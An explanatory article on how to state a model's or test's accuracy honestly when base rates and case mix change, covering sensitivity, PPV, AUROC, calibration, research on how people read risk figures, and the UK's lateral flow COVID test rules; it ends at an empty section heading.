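# How to state a deployed AI model's accuracy honestly when its error rates change

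## What an accuracy figure measures

Many AI models in everyday use decide whether to flag a case. A hospital model flags patients who may have a disease, and software for teachers flags essays that a chatbot may have written. The companies and agencies behind these models usually publish an accuracy figure, which comes from running the model on cases with known answers and counting how often it is right.

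An accuracy statement is anything a provider or user of a model tells others about how often, and for whom, the model is right or wrong. An accuracy figure from a test describes only the cases in that test. In use, the model is applied to other cases, and its error rates can change even if nobody alters it, so a statement may be true of the test but misleading about the use. People also use the word "accuracy" for several different measures, all calculated from the same small table, and one can rise while another falls sharply.

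### The two-by-two table

Suppose someone tests a tool on 1,000 cases, 100 of which have the condition it looks for. To know which 100, the testers need a reference standard, a method for deciding the right answer, such as a biopsy for a suspected tumour. Every case then falls into one of four cells.

| | True case | Not a case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 (true positives) | 45 (false positives) | 135 |
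| Not flagged | 10 (false negatives) | 855 (true negatives) | 865 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Three measures use the column totals, the numbers of true cases and non-cases, as denominators. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the tool flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, here 855 of 900, or 95%. The false positive rate is the share of non-cases that it flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%, and always equals one minus specificity.

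The rows give one measure for flagged cases and one for unflagged cases. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged cases that are true cases, here 90 of 135, or 67%. The negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of unflagged cases that are non-cases, here 855 of 865, or 98.8%. Overall accuracy is the share of all cases the tool got right, here 90 plus 855 out of 1,000, or 94.5%. Machine-learning papers often use "recall" for sensitivity and "precision" for PPV.

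Sensitivity and specificity are conditional on the true outcome, which nobody knows when the model gives its answer, as Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. A doctor with a flagged patient knows only that the model flagged them, and so needs the PPV. Habibzadeh (2025), in *Diagnostic tests performance indices*, goes further and calls sensitivity and specificity useless to clinicians for that reason. Readers commonly take a sensitivity of 90% to mean that a flagged person is 90% likely to have the condition, which would be wrong by 23 percentage points in the table above.

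### Bayes' rule and the base rate

The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of cases that truly have the condition, 10% in the table. Bayes' rule connects it to the PPV:

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The numerator is the share of all cases that are true flags. The denominator adds the share that are false flags, so the fraction equals true flags divided by all flags. The same tool, with the same 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, could also be used where only 2% of cases have the condition.

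| Per 1,000 cases | Base rate 10% | Base rate 2% |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 100 | 20 |
| True flags | 90 | 18 |
| False flags | 45 | 49 |
| PPV | 67% | 27% |
| NPV | 98.8% | 99.8% |
| Overall accuracy | 94.5% | 94.9% |
| Overall accuracy of a tool that flags nobody | 90% | 98% |

The share of flags that are right has fallen from two in three to about one in four. The number of false flags has hardly changed, because there are nearly as many non-cases as before, but the number of true flags has fallen by four fifths. Overall accuracy has risen slightly. It is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the numbers of cases and non-cases, so it moves closer to the specificity as cases become rarer. A tool that never flags anyone finds no cases but has perfect specificity, so at a base rate of 2% its accuracy is three points higher than the working tool's.

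RARE25 was a 2025 contest to build software that spots neoplasia (early cancer, or the abnormal tissue that precedes it) in images of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that raises the risk of cancer. One team's model reached an accuracy of 97.25% on images that the team had held back from training. Its sensitivity on those images was 65.6%, so it missed about a third of the neoplasia. In *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), the organisers, Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, say the accuracy was high largely because most of the images were normal. Neoplasia made up about 5% of the data, so a program that labelled every image normal would have scored about 95%.

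Restating accuracy as the number of people tested per misdiagnosis, an index Habibzadeh describes that is meant to be easier for doctors to grasp, does not help. The example tool scores about 18 at the higher base rate and 20 at the lower one. The useless tool that flags nobody scores better, at 50.

### Thresholds, AUROC and calibration

Most models produce a score rather than a yes or no, and somebody chooses the threshold score above which the model raises a flag. Lowering the threshold catches more true cases but also flags more non-cases, so sensitivity and the false positive rate rise together. Each possible threshold gives the same model a different pair of sensitivity and specificity values.

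ADNEX is a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. Its developers built it on data from 5,909 people recruited between 1999 and 2012. A later external validation, which tests a model on data from a different place or time, included 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019. Of these women, 434 had a malignant tumour. Van Calster and colleagues report that, at a threshold of 10%, the model flagged 578 women, 414 with malignant tumours and 164 with benign ones. Of the 316 it did not flag, 20 had a malignant tumour. These counts give a sensitivity of 95%, a specificity of 64%, a PPV of 72% and an overall accuracy of 79%.

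The model's low specificity is deliberate, although it reduces overall accuracy to 79%, compared with 94.5% for the invented tool. Missing a cancer does more harm than performing too extensive an operation, and a threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one. Clinicians from different countries gave answers from 5% to 40% when asked what threshold they would accept. At 40%, the same model would have a lower sensitivity and a higher specificity, so a sensitivity figure is incomplete without its threshold.

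Researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to describe a model without committing to a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91. The measure depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, although no woman would then reach the 10% threshold.

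An AUROC does not determine a PPV, because the PPV also depends on the threshold and the base rate. In RARE25, the best model had an AUROC of 0.92. The organisers set its threshold so that it found 90% of the neoplasia, then calculated the PPV. On the full test set, with 3,232 neoplasia images and 23,176 normal ones, the PPV was 32%. When they repeatedly drew samples with one neoplasia image per 100 normal ones, the ratio they expect in routine check-ups, the PPV fell to 3.5%, and none of the eleven teams reached 4%. The lower base rate explains nearly all of the fall. A PPV of 32% at 90% sensitivity implies that the model flagged about 27% of normal images, and the same rates with one neoplasia image per 100 normal ones give a PPV of a little over 3%.

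Researchers disagree about whether the AUROC is misleading. Jaspers and colleagues warn that it can mask differences that matter in use, and others advise against using it for rare conditions. Van Calster and colleagues see no grounds for calling it misleading, because it measures ranking correctly whether the condition is rare or common. They also object to fixing a minimum sensitivity such as 90% in advance, as RARE25 did, because the threshold should depend on the consequences of each kind of error. Their defence of the AUROC as a measure of ranking is sound, but they grant that no AUROC value is high enough to prove a model useful. To know what a flag means, a reader still needs the PPV and the base rate behind it.

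Calibration is how closely a model's stated probabilities match what turns out to be true. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 in every 100 patients given a 20% risk have the disease. A model can rank people well and still be badly calibrated, as ADNEX partly was in the external validation, where there were 23% more malignant tumours than its estimates implied.

### The confidence interval

Each of these figures is an estimate from a limited number of cases, and a confidence interval shows how much it could have varied by chance, depending on which cases were sampled. If many testers took samples of the same size from the same population and each calculated a 95% interval, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. ADNEX's overall accuracy of 79% had an interval from 77% to 82%.

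The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends on the number of true cases in the test, which can be small even when the test is large. A test of 1,000 examples at a base rate of 2% contains only 20 true cases. If the tool catches 18 of them, its measured sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% interval runs from about 70% to 97%. If it catches 90 out of 100, the interval narrows to between 83% and 94%. *Medical Diagnostic Tests* (2019), a review of statistical practice, therefore recommends that researchers report sensitivity and specificity together, each with its interval.

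The width of the interval around an accuracy figure also depends on which kind of accuracy it estimates. *New Report*, published by the US standards agency NIST in February 2026, distinguishes a chatbot's benchmark accuracy, its performance on one fixed set of test questions, from its generalized accuracy, its performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they also allow for chance in which questions ended up in the test. The difference between two models can therefore be statistically significant for benchmark accuracy but not for generalized accuracy. Even the wider interval covers only questions similar to those tested, so it doesn't indicate how often the model will be wrong on other kinds of questions.

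### Three kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model was tested on and those it now receives. Its three kinds affect different accuracy figures.

The base rate can change while the condition looks the same in those who have it. A disease may become rarer from one year to the next. More often, according to Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021) in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, the developers caused the difference themselves by building the model on a data set with a far higher proportion of patients than the real population. PPV, NPV and overall accuracy all change, as the two columns of the example showed. Sensitivity, specificity and AUROC don't, because testers calculate sensitivity from true cases alone and specificity from non-cases alone, so the ratio between the groups doesn't matter. Calibration gets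 worse, because the same symptoms are weaker evidence of a disease that has become rare. Anyone who knows the new base rate can easily correct the probabilities with Bayes' rule, without changing the model.

The mix of cases a model is used on can change, becoming easier, harder or just different. Dockès and colleagues give the example of a 2017 competition to predict lung cancer from chest scans. The people scanned were smokers without recent illnesses such as pneumonia, so a winning program used on ordinary patients might mistake signs of another disease for cancer, which would lower its specificity. A change in the mix can also change sensitivity and AUROC, along with the predictive values and overall accuracy. The review *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (2026) reports a large drop of this kind for software that classifies skin lesions. The best algorithm's balanced accuracy, which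 averages the sensitivities for the separate diagnoses, fell from 82.0% on familiar images to 58.8% on a set meant to reflect the variety of clinical practice.

The link between the inputs and the right answer can also change. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) mentions a language model trained before 2023 that is asked which team Lionel Messi plays for. The right answer to the same question is now Inter Miami, but the model may still favour Paris Saint-Germain. In medicine, new treatment guidelines can have a similar effect because they alter how patients with given characteristics fare, according to *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* (2026). Any of the figures can change when this happens, and no formula will correct them, so someone has to collect new cases with up-to-date answers and test the model again.

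| Figure | Base rate changes | Mix of cases changes | Link changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, specificity, false positive rate | Stays | Can move | Can move |
| AUROC | Stays | Can move | Can move |
| PPV and NPV | Moves | Can move | Can move |
| Overall accuracy | Moves | Can move | Can move |
| Calibration | Moves | Stays if the model was well calibrated for every type of case | Can move |

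Changes in the base rate and the mix of cases, which the table separates, tend to occur together, because a clinic where a disease is rarer usually also sees milder forms of it. Van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, nevertheless argues that one can often tell in advance which column to expect. Diagnostic models use symptoms to predict the disease that caused them, and moving between clinics mostly changes how common the disease is, so AUROC should hold and calibration should worsen. Prognostic models use a patient's characteristics to predict a later outcome, and for these AUROC should change and calibration should hold. Van Amsterdam checked this against published tests of heart-disease models and found, as predicted, that AUROC varied more for prognostic models. This is weak support, though, because only 16 of the 1,170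 tests were of diagnostic models.

The argument is most useful when a model breaks the expected pattern. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* (2026) describes a prognostic model that predicts which thyroid cancers will stop responding to radioactive iodine. On patients from a new location, its AUROC stayed close to 0.90, but only about 61 events occurred for every 100 it predicted. By van Amsterdam's reasoning, a different mix of patients would not cause this gap in a well-calibrated prognostic model, so either the calibration was never good or the link between predictors and outcome differs at the new site. Reporting only the AUROC would have hidden the problem.

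## How people read test accuracy: the mammography problem

A reader who knows a tool's sensitivity and false positive rate, and the base rate, still has to combine them to find out how likely a flag is to be correct. Since the early 1980s, psychologists have studied how well people do this, mostly with one question about breast cancer screening and its variants. More recently, researchers have studied how an AI tool's stated accuracy affects whether people follow its advice.

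### One problem in two wordings

The mammography problem goes back to a 1982 study of doctors by Eddy. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* (Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues, 2015) gives the usual version. Among 40-year-old women who attend routine screening, 1% have breast cancer. A woman with breast cancer has an 80% probability of a positive mammogram, and a woman without it has a 9.6% probability. If a woman in this group tests positive, how likely is it that she has breast cancer?

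Bayes' rule gives the PPV. Women who have cancer and test positive make up 1% × 80% = 0.8% of everyone screened, and women who test positive without having cancer make up 99% × 9.6% = 9.5%. Positive results therefore total 10.3%, and the PPV is 0.8 / 10.3 = 7.8%. Eddy reported that 95 out of 100 doctors put the PPV between 70% and 80%. He thought they had confused it with the test's sensitivity. Judging a positive result without considering the base rate is called base-rate neglect.

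The second version describes the same test in counts. Out of every 1,000 women screened, 10 have breast cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive. Of the 990 without breast cancer, 95 also test positive. The question is how many of the women who test positive have breast cancer. The reader only has to add 8 and 95 to get 103 positive results, and 8 of those 103 women have breast cancer, the same 7.8%.

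Counts like these, all taken from one imagined group, are called natural frequencies. They already include the base rate, because the 8 and the 95 come from subgroups of the right relative size. Counts from separate groups, such as "80 of every 100 women with cancer" and "96 of every 1,000 women without it", are also correct, but the reader still has to account for the base rate.

### How much the counts help

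Gigerenzer and Hoffrage introduced the comparison between percentages and natural frequencies in 1995. *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers* (Hoffrage, Hafenbrädl and Bouquet, 2015) reports that the share of correct answers in that study rose from 16% with percentages to 46% with natural frequencies, without any instruction in how to solve the problems. The result challenged Kahneman and Tversky's conclusion from earlier experiments that people do not reason in a Bayesian way at all.

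Hoffrage and Gigerenzer found a similar gap among experienced doctors. They asked 24 of them how likely it was that a person with a positive screening test had bowel cancer, given a base rate of 0.3%, a sensitivity of 50% and a false positive rate of 3%. The right answer is about 5%. The doctors' estimates ranged from 1% to 99%, and only one came close. Another 24 doctors got the same information in natural frequencies, and 16 of them found the answer.

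These are among the better results. McDowell and Jacobs's meta-analysis found that on average 4% of people solved the percentage version and 24% the natural-frequency version, as Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018) report in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*. Success rates vary widely with the participants and the problem, so the average doesn't reliably predict how a particular audience will do.

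Natural frequencies also help with harder problems. Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues gave 64 advanced medical students in Berlin four tasks, two in percentages and two in natural frequencies. One task added unclear test results to the mammography problem, one involved two diseases, and the others involved two or three tests. Students solved 7% of the percentage versions and 45% of the natural-frequency versions. In the task with two tests, 80 of 10,000 women have cancer and a positive mammogram, and 950 have a positive mammogram without cancer. An ultrasound scan is then positive for 76 of the 80 and 38 of the 950. Of the 114 women with two positive results, 76 have cancer, or 67%. Someone working from percentages has to apply Bayes' rule twice to reach the same answer.

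Managers and business students benefited less from natural frequencies. Hoffrage, Hafenbrädl and Bouquet tested 181 executives and 259 students on business problems, such as finding which supplier had delivered a defective part. They got 19.7% of answers right with percentages and 38.8% with natural frequencies. Most of the wrong answers were too low, the opposite of Eddy's result. In the supplier problem, supplier A delivers 30% of the parts, and 15% of its parts are defective, compared with 10% of the other supplier's. The probability that a defective part came from A is 39%, so anyone who answered 15% would have guessed too low. Confusing sensitivity with PPV makes a tool look better than it is when true cases are rare, and can make it look worse when they are common.

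A tree diagram also helps. It starts with the whole group, splits it into people with and without the disease, then splits each branch by test result. For *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning* (2021), Binder, Krauss and colleagues gave 111 medical students four problems about HIV, breast cancer, rubella and trisomy. Each student saw one problem in each of four forms.

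| Form of the problem | Correct answers | Median time for a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages, text | 6% | 9 min 59 s |
| Percentages, tree | 22% | 5 min 47 s |
| Natural frequencies, text | 42% | 4 min 13 s |
| Natural frequencies, tree | 60% | 2 min 55 s |

The first time is unreliable because it comes from only about seven people, 6% of the 111 students. The students could also use calculators and take as long as they liked, which few readers of a product page would do.

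Pregnancy screening is a particularly hard case because the base rates are low. *Improving patient understanding of prenatal screening tests* (West and Brase, 2023) used realistic figures for three genetic conditions, for which 2.5% to 16% of positive results were right. The study tested 399 students and then 429 adults recruited online. Almost nobody solved the percentage version, but 27% to 29% of the students and 37% to 40% of the online adults solved the version with natural frequencies. The gap may be somewhat inflated because everyone had to answer in counts, so only the percentage group had to convert.

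Both groups gave the screening tests similar ratings for usefulness. West and Brase conclude that people do not notice how much the format affects their understanding. They may be right, but participants rated how useful the test would be to expectant parents, and a person can find a test useful without finding its description clear.

### What an hour of training adds

Teaching people to convert percentages into counts also works. Feufel, Keller and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?*, gave 577 final-year medical students an hour of training with tree diagrams. Correct answers to a percentage problem rose from 36% to 64%, and answers to a natural-frequency problem from 68% to 89%. One problem was about poisonous mushrooms and the other about a choir, so the gap between them can't be attributed to format alone. The students answered the same two questions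 before and after the training, with no untrained group for comparison, so some of the gain could come from seeing the questions twice.

*Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) reviews an experiment in which one group learned to put numbers into Bayes' rule and another learned to draw counts. Five weeks later, the first group had fallen back to about 20% correct, while the second was still doing well. But when the experimenters offered a reward for good performance, the people who had learned the formula stayed at about 70%, and some said they had practised. People can learn either method, but they seem to retain the counting method with less effort.

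### Why counts help

There are two main explanations. One, known as ecological rationality, comes from Gigerenzer and Hoffrage. Someone who learns about a risk by meeting cases one after another, as a doctor does over the years, ends up with counts that include the base rate. They call this natural sampling, and argue that the human mind evolved to work with information in this form. They compare the mind to a calculator built for Arabic numerals, which can do the arithmetic but fails when someone enters Roman numerals.

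According to the nested-sets account, the benefit comes from seeing how the groups fit inside one another. The wording about 1,000 women shows that the 8 are part of the 10 and the 10 are part of the 1,000. Supporters of this account expect any presentation that shows the parts and the whole to help, whether or not it uses counts.

Some of the evidence Fenwick and colleagues review favours the second account. In one training study, students who learned with wording about chances did as well as students who learned with frequencies, when both had diagrams. In another, medical students solved 70% to 73% of problems when the diagrams showed every relevant percentage, and 80% when the same diagrams showed natural frequencies. But the two accounts are hard to separate. Defenders of ecological rationality say their theory included part-whole structure from the start, and both camps agree that natural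 frequencies leave the reader less to calculate.

The advantage of counts shrinks or reverses when there is little to calculate. Stegmüller, Binder and Krauss (2024), in *How general is the natural frequency effect?*, studied questions about joint probabilities, such as the share of all women who both have cancer and test positive. A two-by-two table of percentages contains that figure in one of its cells. In two earlier experiments that they summarise, people answered such questions correctly more often from tables of percentages than from tables of counts (96% versus 79% in one experiment, 78% versus 52% in the other). People also did better with percentages in the two-by-two table in the new experiment. Counts therefore seem to be most useful when they save the reader a calculation.

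### Why most people still get it wrong

Even with natural frequencies, the better format, an average of only 24% of people answer correctly. To find out why, Weber and colleagues examined the written work of 180 students, most of them training to teach mathematics. Each student solved one problem in percentages and one in natural frequencies, about heroin addiction or drunk driving. In 49% of the natural-frequency problems, the students converted the counts back into percentages before calculating.

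Students who kept the counts they were given got 61% right, while those who converted them to percentages got 9% right. On the percentage problems, the few who converted to counts got 53% right, against 13% for the rest. Weber and colleagues suggest that years of school exercises in probability had made percentages the students' usual method, and that some may have thought counts were not proper mathematics.

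Because the students chose their own method, the better ones might have chosen counts more often. But students on the most demanding teaching course used counts about as often as the others, even though they got 50% right and the others 21%. Still, the experiment cannot prove that choosing counts caused the better answers, and its participants knew more mathematics than most readers of an accuracy statement.

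In nearly all these experiments, readers have to work out the PPV themselves. A provider who knows the base rate can print the PPV for them, for instance as "8 of the 103 women who tested positive had cancer". The low success rates are a good reason to do this, and they do not show that readers would misunderstand the printed figure. However, a user in a place where the condition is rarer would have to recalculate the PPV, and most people cannot.

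### Base rates and AI advice

People who use an AI tool usually see its advice on particular cases, whether or not they see published figures. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) tested whether that advice can change how people treat base rates. The 46 participants, all living in the UK, decided whether invented patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, based on symptoms common to all three. The instructions gave the base rates in words, describing dengue as very rare in Europe. Participants made a choice, saw an AI tool's advice and could then change their minds. They did this 60 times with each of two tools, one trained on equal numbers of cases of the three diseases and the other mostly on dengue cases.

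Advice from the balanced tool lowered people's odds of choosing dengue over a cold by about a fifth, while advice from the unbalanced tool raised them by more than half, so the odds were twice as high with the unbalanced tool. With the unbalanced tool, people also chose dengue more often as the trials went on, even before they saw its advice on a new patient. When participants were wrong at first and the tool was right, they switched to its answer 55% of the time with the balanced tool but only 12% of the time with the unbalanced one. Many seem to have noticed that the unbalanced tool favoured dengue and stopped trusting it, although it continued to influence their dengue answers.

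The study is small, and the researchers treat their analysis of base rates as exploratory because they changed it after registering their plans. They also chose the cases so that each tool was wrong exactly half the time, whereas in the tools' own tests the balanced one was right 82% of the time and the unbalanced one 73%. Even in the balanced set, a third of the patients had dengue, which the instructions called very rare. The results suggest that a tool's advice can outweigh what people have read about base rates, but they give little indication of how strong this effect would be with a tool that is usually right.

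### Stated accuracy and experienced accuracy

In *Designing Alternative Representations of Confusion Matrices to Support Non-Expert Public Understanding*, Shen, Jin and colleagues (2020) studied how lay readers understand a confusion matrix, the two-by-two table of a model's correct and incorrect predictions. Interviews and a survey of 102 people showed that lay readers had trouble with terms such as "false positive" and did not know which way to read the table. The researchers then asked 483 people online to find and compare figures for two groups of defendants, using different versions of the matrix. The figures were real results from COMPAS, software that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Replacing the technical terms with plain descriptions, such as people labelled high risk who did not reoffend, significantly improved understanding. Among the redesigned layouts,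 flow charts helped people most in answering correctly.

People who understand an accuracy figure do not always use it well. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, ran large randomised experiments in which lay people made predictions, saw a model's predictions and could revise their own. They measured trust by how often people changed their answer to match the model's, and by asking them. Stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed both affected trust, and what people observed could change the effect of the stated figure. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, also showed people the model's confidence in each prediction. Confidence changed how accurate people believed the model to be, but stated and observed accuracy generally had more effect on whether they followed it. He, Buijsman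 and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, explained the stated figure with familiar analogies. People understood it better, but did not necessarily make better use of the system.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were told that an AI had been right about 76% of the time, but they scored well below that when they used it. They answered 37.0% of the questions correctly alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answers, and 48.8% after also reading its explanations, although their confidence had risen. Copying every AI answer would have been expected to score about 76%. The reported statistics imply only about 27 participants, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the 26-point gap between the AI's accuracy and the participants' score after seeing its answers is large.

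*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), the most thorough recent test, showed 418 people in the UK 15 predictions each by a model that looks for melanoma in photographs. Everyone learned the model's overall accuracy in simple terms. Beyond that, some saw no examples, some saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident predictions or both, and one group also read a warning that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the result. The researchers also varied which 15 cases people saw, so the model performed better for some people than for others.

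Seeing examples made little difference. The warning changed people's ratings of individual predictions, but not consistently, and had no clear effect on their general trust in the system. Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction they had read, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The set of cases accounted for 6.8% of the variation in people's accuracy estimates, and the introduction for another 5.0%. The set's share rose to about a third only when the researchers analysed the gap between each estimate and the model's true performance. Part of that rise is automatic, because the set of cases also determines most of the performance figures used to calculate the gap.

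Participants did not appear to get better at judging the AI model over the 15 cases, though the researchers could not fit a reliable statistical model to test this directly. Participants also gave nearly identical answers when asked how much they trusted a prediction, how trustworthy it was and how accurate it was. A provider who asks users whether they trust a tool may therefore learn little about whether they know its error rate.

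### What remains untested

The two lines of research barely overlap. Psychologists have given people the sensitivity and false positive rate of a medical test, along with the base rate of the condition, and asked for the PPV, but participants did not use the test's results as advice on a series of cases. Most of the experiments with AI gave people a single overall accuracy instead. Von Felten and colleagues asked participants to estimate the PPV of the advice they received, but did not report the answers in their paper.

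None of the experiments described here changed the base rate after people had read an accuracy statement, so they don't show whether people would adjust their reliance or notice a revised figure. The participants were mostly students or paid volunteers judging invented cases, apart from a few groups of doctors and managers. From the mammography experiments, it is reasonable to guess that a teacher with a flagged essay or a police officer with a facial recognition match would read "8 of 103" more cautiously than "80% sensitivity", but nobody in those experiments had such a decision to make.

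## COVID-19 tests: what a result meant as infection rates changed

Between early May and late December 2021, the share of people in England who had COVID-19 rose from about 1 in 1,340 to about 1 in 15. Officials' estimate of the specificity of lateral flow tests (quick home tests) hardly changed that year, but the chance that a positive result was correct changed a great deal. From January 2021 to January 2022, officials changed the rules on what to do after a positive result three times.

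A lateral flow test detects viral proteins in a swab and gives a result within 30 minutes. A PCR (polymerase chain reaction) test detects the virus's genetic material, which a laboratory copies many times, so the test can detect much smaller amounts of virus. As *Weekly statistics for rapid asymptomatic testing in England* (2021) explains, people without symptoms mostly took lateral flow tests, and people with symptoms took PCR tests.

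### When a positive result needed a second test

Until late January 2021, officials asked people with a positive lateral flow result to confirm it with a PCR test, so that fewer would isolate because of a false positive. On 27 January they dropped this request for tests taken at supervised sites. Westlake (2021) explained the change in *Information*, a letter to colleagues in higher education. More than 1% of people in England had the virus, and at that level officials expected a positive lateral flow result to be about as trustworthy as a positive PCR result. Below 1%, false positives would make up a larger share of positive results. People who tested themselves at home still needed a PCR test to confirm a positive result, because some might report the wrong result.

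Officials restored the second test for everyone on 30 March. They gave two reasons in *COVID-19* (2021), a blog post on the UK Health Security Agency's website. Infections had become much rarer, which made a positive result more likely to be false, and laboratories could identify new variants only from PCR samples. The Office for National Statistics estimated from a household survey that about 1 in 340 people in England were infected (*Coronavirus (COVID-19) Infection Survey, UK*, 2021). The rate had probably been level for two weeks, so it had fallen below Westlake's 1% mark some time before the rule changed.

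On 11 January 2022, officials again dropped the second test for most people. Omicron was spreading, and ONS estimated that 1 in 15 people in England had the virus in the last week of 2021. UKHSA's press notice *Confirmatory PCR tests to be temporarily suspended for positive lateral flow test* (2022) said that over 97% of positives were likely to be true if the infection rate was above 2%. UKHSA's *5 things to know about recent changes to testing* (2022) also gave as reasons the very high demand for tests and the wish to keep PCR tests for the people who most needed them.

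### What a positive result was worth

The official sensitivity and specificity figures come from *Lateral flow device specificity in phase 4 (post-marketing) surveillance* (Wolf, Hulmes and Hopkins, 2021), which compared lateral flow and PCR results for 8,223 people. Of the 677 with a positive PCR test, 339 had also tested positive on a lateral flow test, so the sensitivity was 50.1%. Of the 7,546 with a negative PCR test, 21 had tested positive on a lateral flow test, so the specificity was 99.72%.

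That calculation assumes PCR results are always correct. If PCR missed about 6% of infections, all 21 people could have had the virus, and the lateral flow test would have produced no false positives. To narrow the range, Wolf and colleagues examined 25,779 positive results from community test sites that they could match to a PCR test taken within five days. PCR confirmed 93.7% of them, compared with the 87.2% they expected from a specificity of 99.72%. The best fit was a specificity of 99.97%, with PCR detecting 94.8% of infections.

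Schools and colleges carried out 999,353 tests, of which 2,332 were positive. A specificity of 99.72% would have produced about 2,800 false positives, more than the total number of positives, so the test's true specificity must have been higher, at least in schools.

For a test with a sensitivity of 50.1% and a specificity of 99.97%, Bayes' rule gives these results at the highest and lowest infection rates above. The lowest rate comes from ONS (2021).

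| Per million people tested | 1 in 15 infected (late December 2021) | 1 in 1,340 infected (early May 2021) |
|---|---|---|
| People with the virus | 66,667 | 746 |
| True positives | 33,400 | 374 |
| False positives | 280 | 300 |
| PPV | 99.2% | 55.5% |
| NPV | 96.6% | 99.96% |

In December a positive result was almost certainly right. In May it was only slightly more likely to be right than wrong, so a second test made sense. With the lower specificity of 99.72%, the PPV would have been 93% in December and 12% in May. A difference of a quarter of a percentage point in specificity affects the PPV far more when infections are rare than when they are common.

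These figures assume that people who took the tests had the virus as often as everyone else. At the end-of-March rate of 1 in 340, the same calculation gives a PPV of 83%. Public Health England figures in *Lab checks return matching result for 82% of positive rapid Covid tests* (Guernsey Press, 2021) show that laboratories confirmed 82% of the 16,930 positives they checked between 8 March and 4 April. The close match is partly luck, because only 55% of people with a positive result had it checked, and the PCR tests used for checking also make mistakes.

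Those mistakes are another argument for dropping the second test when infections are common. Suppose 5% of people have the virus and PCR finds 95% of infections. Of 10,000 people who take a lateral flow test, about 250 get a true positive and about 4 get a false positive. PCR will correctly clear those 4, but will also miss about 12 of the 250. Wolf and colleagues calculated that a negative PCR after a positive lateral flow test would then be right only 24% of the time, so most people released from isolation by the second test would have had the virus. At an infection rate of 0.5%, the negative PCR would be right 77% of the time.

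Officials' public explanations were mostly true but easy to misread. The 2022 blog post states that fewer than 3 in every 10,000 tests give a false positive. That is a share of all tests, but someone who tested positive could easily mistake it for the chance that their own result was wrong. The figure would have been just as correct in May 2021, when 45 of every 100 positives would have been false. Camden Council's *Change to guidance on confirmatory PCR tests FAQs* told residents more plainly, "The test is more reliable when there is more coronavirus around." This is correct for positive results, but negative results become less reliable, as the NPV row shows.

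### Why sensitivity figures differed so widely

An early government announcement included the claim that lateral flow tests could be "reliable, highly sensitive technology" (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2025). An ordinary reader would have concluded that the tests missed few infections. Wolf and colleagues' figures from studies in November 2020 show that the tests missed half of the infections PCR found, and more in some places.

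| Where people took the tests | PCR positives | Lateral flow sensitivity | Lateral flow positives among PCR negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional test sites | 373 of 1,687 (22%) | 57.4% | 0.38% |
| York | 125 of 605 (21%) | 50.4% | 1.88% |
| Manchester | 91 of 405 (22%) | 37.4% | 1.27% |
| Liverpool | 88 of 5,526 (1.6%) | 31.8% | 0.06% |

Regional test sites mainly served people with symptoms, while Liverpool offered tests to the whole city, including people who felt well. Chance does not explain the gap between them, because the 95% intervals do not overlap (about 52% to 62% for the regional sites and about 23% to 42% for Liverpool).

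Much of the difference comes from the amount of virus in people's noses and throats. A lateral flow test does not copy what it finds, so it needs a lot of virus to show a line. UKHSA's *Lateral flow device performance data* confirms that the tests are more sensitive at higher viral loads. People with recent symptoms usually carry a lot of virus. Testing a whole city also finds people at the start or end of an infection, when PCR can detect traces of virus but a lateral flow test often can't. In the laboratory, testers can choose how much virus to put in a sample, so the measured sensitivity depends partly on that choice.

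One study in 20 general practices reported a sensitivity of 95.4%. *Response to the letter by Prof Jonathan Deeks* estimated how many infections the study might have missed among the 1,525 patients who were not given PCR tests. The adjusted sensitivity was still at least 92.4%. But the adjustment relied on the doctors' memories of which patients should have had a PCR test, and ordinary mass testing would include far more people with little virus.

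Officials had a reasonable defence of the tests, because people with little virus are less likely to infect others. In the January 2022 press notice, they said the tests found over 80% of people with high viral loads. That figure and a sensitivity of 50% can both be correct, because they count different people as cases. The higher figure is more relevant to someone deciding whether to visit an elderly relative, who mainly needs to know whether they are infectious, while someone who wants to know whether a sore throat is COVID-19 needs the lower figure or, better, a PCR test.

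### The spectrum effect

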